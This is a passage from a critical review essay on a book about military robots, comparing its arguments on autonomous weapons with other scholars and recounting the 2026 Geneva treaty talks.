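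This seems to mix several events. In October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun went out of control during an exercise at Lohatla in South Africa and killed nine soldiers. They were taking part in the exercise, not watching from bleachers, and military investigators reportedly blamed a broken spring pin. The spectators and the toilet fan come from stories about the M247 Sergeant York, an American anti-aircraft vehicle that the Pentagon canceled in 1985. At a demonstration in 1982, a prototype aimed its guns at the reviewing stand and the guests dived for cover, but it did not shoot them. On another occasion, its radar supposedly picked out the toilet fan as a target.

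The mistake matters because Springer uses the story to show that a machine can do exactly what its programmers asked and still kill its own side, and a broken pin doesn't show that. The Patriot missile battery would have been a better example. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots misidentified a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen, although both batteries had human crews. The Patriot is a defensive weapon and so falls outside the dark triad, but these deaths suggest that Springer is too comfortable with such weapons.

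### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

Springer sums up the rules of wartime behavior in two principles. *Discrimination* means that attackers must be able to aim at combatants and must spare civilians whenever possible. *Proportionality*, as he uses the word, means that force should fit the kind of conflict, so that a state does not answer a border incursion with a nuclear strike. (In the law of war, it usually means that the civilian harm an attacker expects must not be excessive compared with the military gain.)

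Autonomous weapons do not obviously fail Springer's test for discrimination. In the 2015 essay, he thought it would be easy to combine facial recognition with an armed aircraft to make a "flying assassin" that searches for one person and kills only that person. The bombers of the Second World War were far less discriminate. But a weapon that recognizes a face may not detect that the person is trying to surrender, and Springer told Whitt that people are much better than machines at judging what an expression means.

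The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known case that robots could follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, and it feels no fear or desire for revenge. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block the illegal ones. He compares robots with real soldiers, whose conduct is often poor. He cited a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians.

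Nobody has shown that such a governor would work in a real battle, and Arkin himself has supported a moratorium until robots can meet his standard. His proposal also depends on armies choosing to use the governor. A government that wanted a massacre could leave it out, and its robots would be as obedient as Arkin's. I therefore think Springer's fear of obedient machines is a more serious objection than his point about punishment.

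Others argue that existing law is enough. A commander who orders an attack with a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians already breaks the law, even if no person pulls the trigger. Springer disagrees, because he thinks robots have changed war so much that the old rules no longer fit. Existing law is weakest on accidents that nobody could have foreseen, since a war crime generally requires intent or recklessness. No one would go to prison for such an accident, though the victims' government could still demand compensation.

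### Banning a weapon that works

In 2015 Springer wrote that only an outright ban on autonomous lethal robots, with real enforcement, stood a chance of preventing the slaughter he expected. He thought the effort would fail unless the United States led it. In the 2018 preface he asks only for "preventive measures". He also writes that military robots are here to stay because they are too effective for states to give up voluntarily, which seems to rule out a ban.

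The two positions are compatible if that sentence is about robots in general and the ban would cover only the autonomous weapons that Springer says no state had yet fielded for attack. States find it easier to renounce a weapon they do not have. In 1995, for example, they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had regularly used them.

But blinding lasers were never very important to armies, and Springer expects autonomous weapons to be "extremely effective". By his reasoning, states would abandon a ban on them once they felt threatened. Similarly, in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the treaty that bans antipersonnel mines because they feared Russia.

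A ban would also be hard to enforce if a software update could turn a permitted weapon into a banned one. If the ban exempted the defensive weapons that Springer accepts, inspectors would have to judge whether a weapon was for attack or defense, which often depends on where an army puts it.

### The talks in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which includes the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons, and most governments were willing. On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico,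 wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, proposed a slower schedule of 30 days over two years.

The parties met in Geneva from November 16. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The meeting still ended early on November 21 with no mandate to negotiate them.

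Løvold (2026), who advocates a treaty, describes the last night of the Geneva talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Under the draft as it stood at about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. States now have until 2028 to elaborate, by consensus, an instrument that may not be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, as calling the outcome "a significant step forward".

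Russia did most of the blocking, but the United States also opposed a mandate for binding rules. The United States largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls under existing law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Guardian. China's position has been more ambiguous. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. It also defined them narrowly, as machines that nobody can stop once they have started, which few armies would want. Løvold, describing the final night, names Russia and the United States as the objectors and does not mention China.

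The failure fits Springer's warning that a ban needs American leadership, but he may have overrated what that leadership could achieve. Under the consensus rule, Russia could have stopped the talks even if the United States had led them. Supporters of a treaty, including the political scientist Denise Garcia, who backs one in a later book, could try to negotiate it outside the CCW, where no state could veto it. Other governments negotiated treaties on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions this way, but Russia, China and the United States never joined either one. A ban without them would leave out the rivals whose arms race Springer most wants to prevent.

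## How the book was received, and who disagrees

*Outsourcing War to Machines* seems to have had little influence on the debate about banning autonomous weapons. A search by title turns up no review of it, although a military journal such as *Joint Force Quarterly* or the *Naval War College Review* may have published one. Scholarly citations are also hard to find.

### Attention to the book and the handbook

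The clearest sign of interest in the book is Springer and Whitt's 2020 podcast for the Army War College. Whitt introduced Springer as the book's author and let him explain his views at length, but she did not test his evidence or challenge his garbled story about the South African gun. The interview shows that a colleague at another service's college found the subject worth an episode, but it is weak evidence of how a critic would judge the argument.

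A commenter on the podcast's page raised a problem that Springer had not discussed. Robots that work beside soldiers can record what the soldiers do, including any war crimes, and send the recordings to senior commanders at once. The commenter worried that those commanders would then overrule the people on the spot. Springer expects robots to make accountability harder, but these recordings could make it easier to hold soldiers accountable. The recordings would help only if the commanders who received them wanted to act, and after the My Lai massacre several officers helped cover it up.

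Springer's 2013 handbook, *Military Robots and Drones*, did get a review, in the librarians' journal *Reference and User Services Quarterly*. Anita Slack, a librarian at Vincennes University in Indiana, found that most books on military robots covered only ethics or technical details. She valued Springer's for its history, which traces the idea of robots back to Homer, and for its detailed chronology and coverage of countries other than the United States. Her review supports his later complaint that other books on military robots neglect history, but she was advising libraries on what to buy and did not check his historical claims. She also praised his balance. His later work is less balanced, and he told Whitt that he was "100% a pessimist" about autonomous weapons.

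The timing of the book's release in 2018 probably didn't help its reception. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* came out two months later and drew reviews from Publishers Weekly, the legal site Lawfare and the Arms Control Association's magazine, where Klare called it "essential reading". Even Air University, the Air Force institution that runs Springer's college, reviewed Scharre's book in its journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Air University later published a review of another competing book, *Warfare in the Robotics Age* (2024), by Ash Rossiter and Peter Layton.

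None of Springer's main rivals is known to cite him. Scharre could hardly have used a book that appeared so shortly before his own. Rossiter and Layton had more time before publishing *Warfare in the Robotics Age* (2024), but none of the 104 notes to their opening chapter mentions Springer. They use P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) as their example of the view that robots will transform war as tanks and airplanes did. Singer's subtitle included the words "robotics revolution" nine years before Springer's did. Scharre, Rossiter and Layton disagree with positions that Springer holds, but none of them is replying to him.

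### How far the revolution has gone

Springer called his first chapter "The Revolution Has Arrived", but Rossiter and Layton think the near-term revolution is "largely confined to potential at present". Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Rossiter and Layton point out that scholars have no agreed threshold for a military revolution, so any line between revolutionary and ordinary change is arbitrary. Springer also counts remotely piloted aircraft as military robots, which makes it easier for him to say the revolution has begun.

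The more important disagreement is about how fast armed forces will adopt the machines. Springer expects them to rush to do so once autonomous weapons prove effective. Rossiter and Layton expect adoption to take longer than many analysts think, even when the technology is easy to obtain. Armed forces are bureaucracies designed to do established tasks the same way every time. A new weapon may require different units and training, and it may threaten officers whose careers depend on the old one. These officers will accept a robot more readily if it helps them do their existing work.

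Rossiter and Layton give the example of Giulio Douhet, the air power theorist whose predictions Springer uses as a warning. In 1921 Douhet asked only for an auxiliary air arm for the army and navy. Six years later he admitted that he had toned down his ideas to avoid offending senior people. Rossiter and Layton suggest that only a serious military upset may speed up change, as when Prussia reformed its army after its collapse in 1806.

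They also worry less than Springer about adopting robots late. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but Japan and the United States gained more from it. Springer could accept that example, since he never claimed that the first adopter always wins. An older argument they cite from economic history would be harder for him to answer. It holds that a latecomer can copy proven technology without paying for the research, and has fewer vested interests defending the old equipment. If this is true of robots, being late is dangerous mainly when a war starts before the latecomer has caught up.

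Since the war in Ukraine, Rossiter and Layton's phrase "largely confined to potential" looks too cautious for remotely piloted aircraft. The war also fits the idea that armies change quickly under severe pressure. For weapons that choose their own targets, their description was still more accurate than Springer's chapter title in late 2026. They quote Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. By that rule, Springer could be right about the direction of war but decades too early.

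Another disagreement is about what robots could change even in the long run. Springer told Whitt that they are altering both "the nature and the character of warfare". Strategists who follow the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz usually distinguish the two. The character of war is how people fight, which changes all the time, while its nature is what all wars have in common, such as violence, political purpose and uncertainty. Rossiter and Layton cite the historian Williamson Murray, who doubted that any technology could change war's nature, because no computer can foresee all the ways an enemy will adapt.

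Murray's argument seems stronger. In Ukraine, each side has kept finding ways around the other's jamming. Springer's claim is also hard to reconcile with his own forecast of a robot war that ends in slaughter. Such a war would use new weapons, but it would still be a violent struggle to break an enemy's will, as Clausewitz described.

### Whether people still make the decisions

Anthony King, a professor of war studies at the University of Exeter, disagrees with Springer about what armed forces want from AI. In *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), he argues that they use it mainly to help people make judgments, and much less to replace them. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* finds substantial support for this in his operational and technological evidence. King also considers a much shorter period than Springer. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review*, he examines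 how AI is shaping combat now and what it will do in the next five years, not what it might achieve in 20 to 40.

This makes King's argument easier to test but harder to use against Springer, who gives no dates. The two disagree about whether armed forces will remain reluctant to give up control, since King sees AI as dependent on the people and organizations that use it.

Even if King is right that people still approve the attacks, their approval may provide little oversight. A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, describes cases in his book where targets come so fast that people merely ratify an algorithm's selections. King anticipates this objection, arguing that when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". The reviewer accepts this as a sociological point but objects that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight. The reviewer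 also faults King for mentioning *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily, only once and never applying it to his own cases.

Reporting from Gaza shows how cursory human approval of targets can become. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its information systems were only tools for analysts.

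If the report is accurate, Lavender is a problem for Springer as well as King. A person approved each strike, so Springer would classify the system as having a human in the loop. It would also fall outside his dark triad because it was not fully autonomous. As with the Phalanx, his categories do not account for time, so an officer who studies a target for an hour counts the same as one who glances at it.

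Springer's remarks to Whitt about civilian life suggest how this kind of approval could become normal. Airliners often land themselves and some subway trains have no driver, and he thinks such things are gradually reducing people's wish to have a human in charge. He also suggested that an autopilot able to overrule the pilot might have prevented the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a pilot deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain. But trust that people acquire from civilian machines, which nobody is trying to deceive, would be a poor guide to how a weapon behaves when an enemy is trying to fool it.

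### Restraint or a treaty

Scharre shares Springer's fear of an arms race but differs on the remedy. He served as an Army Ranger, then worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, and for *Army of None* he interviewed specialists and watched demonstrations. Springer relies much more on historical precedent. Carvin (2018) also uses history in *War Machines*, her review of Scharre's book, which begins with Richard Gatling. He wrote in 1877 that his gun could replace 100 riflemen and so greatly reduce casualties. The First World War proved him wrong, and his example is a better warning about bloodless war than Springer's sieges are.

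Scharre also gives a better example than My Lai of why a person should make the decision. In Afghanistan, a girl of five or six circled his sniper team's position while apparently herding goats, and the soldiers later concluded that she had been scouting for the Taliban. He believes the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but none of them considered it. A robot that followed those laws perfectly might have killed her. Better software or stricter discipline would not have helped the girl, though they might seem to be the answer to Springer's examples, which are mostly of soldiers or machines doing something plainly wrong.

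Scharre prefers restraint to the outright ban that Springer wanted in 2015. According to a review at Defense.info, he thinks written agreements will not stop states that really want autonomous weapons. He wants governments to agree on which uses of autonomy are appropriate and which give up human judgment where war requires it. He is also interested in "centaur" teams of people and machines.

The Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, shows one advantage of focusing on uses. According to a summary of a 2019 *Economist* article at civilresistance.info, the Harop can count as either a remotely controlled weapon or an autonomous robot, depending on the software it is running. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore have to cover some Harops and not others, while a rule about use could forbid an army from using any Harop against people without approval. Such a rule would still be hard to verify.

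Scharre's approach also requires rivals to agree, but they can begin with less than a treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement provided for no inspections or penalties, and it covered a decision that neither government wanted to hand to a machine. Similar promises about cheap attack drones would be harder to get, because armies have much stronger reasons to automate them.

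Denise Garcia of Northeastern University is closer to Springer. In a 2018 article, *Lethal Artificial Intelligence and Change*, she argued that AI weapons would change the nature of warfare and that states should act before the harm occurs. She later argued for international rules at greater length in *The AI Military Race*. She relies less than Springer on American leadership and more on cooperation among other governments, scientists and campaigners.

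The history of antipersonnel mines gives her view some support. The United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning them, but it has barely used them since 1991, and for decades it did not export them. The treaty cannot explain all of this restraint, since the export moratorium dates from 1992 and the American military had other ways to defend its positions. The restraint also weakened in November 2024, the same month as Biden's statement with Xi, when Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine to slow the Russian advance.
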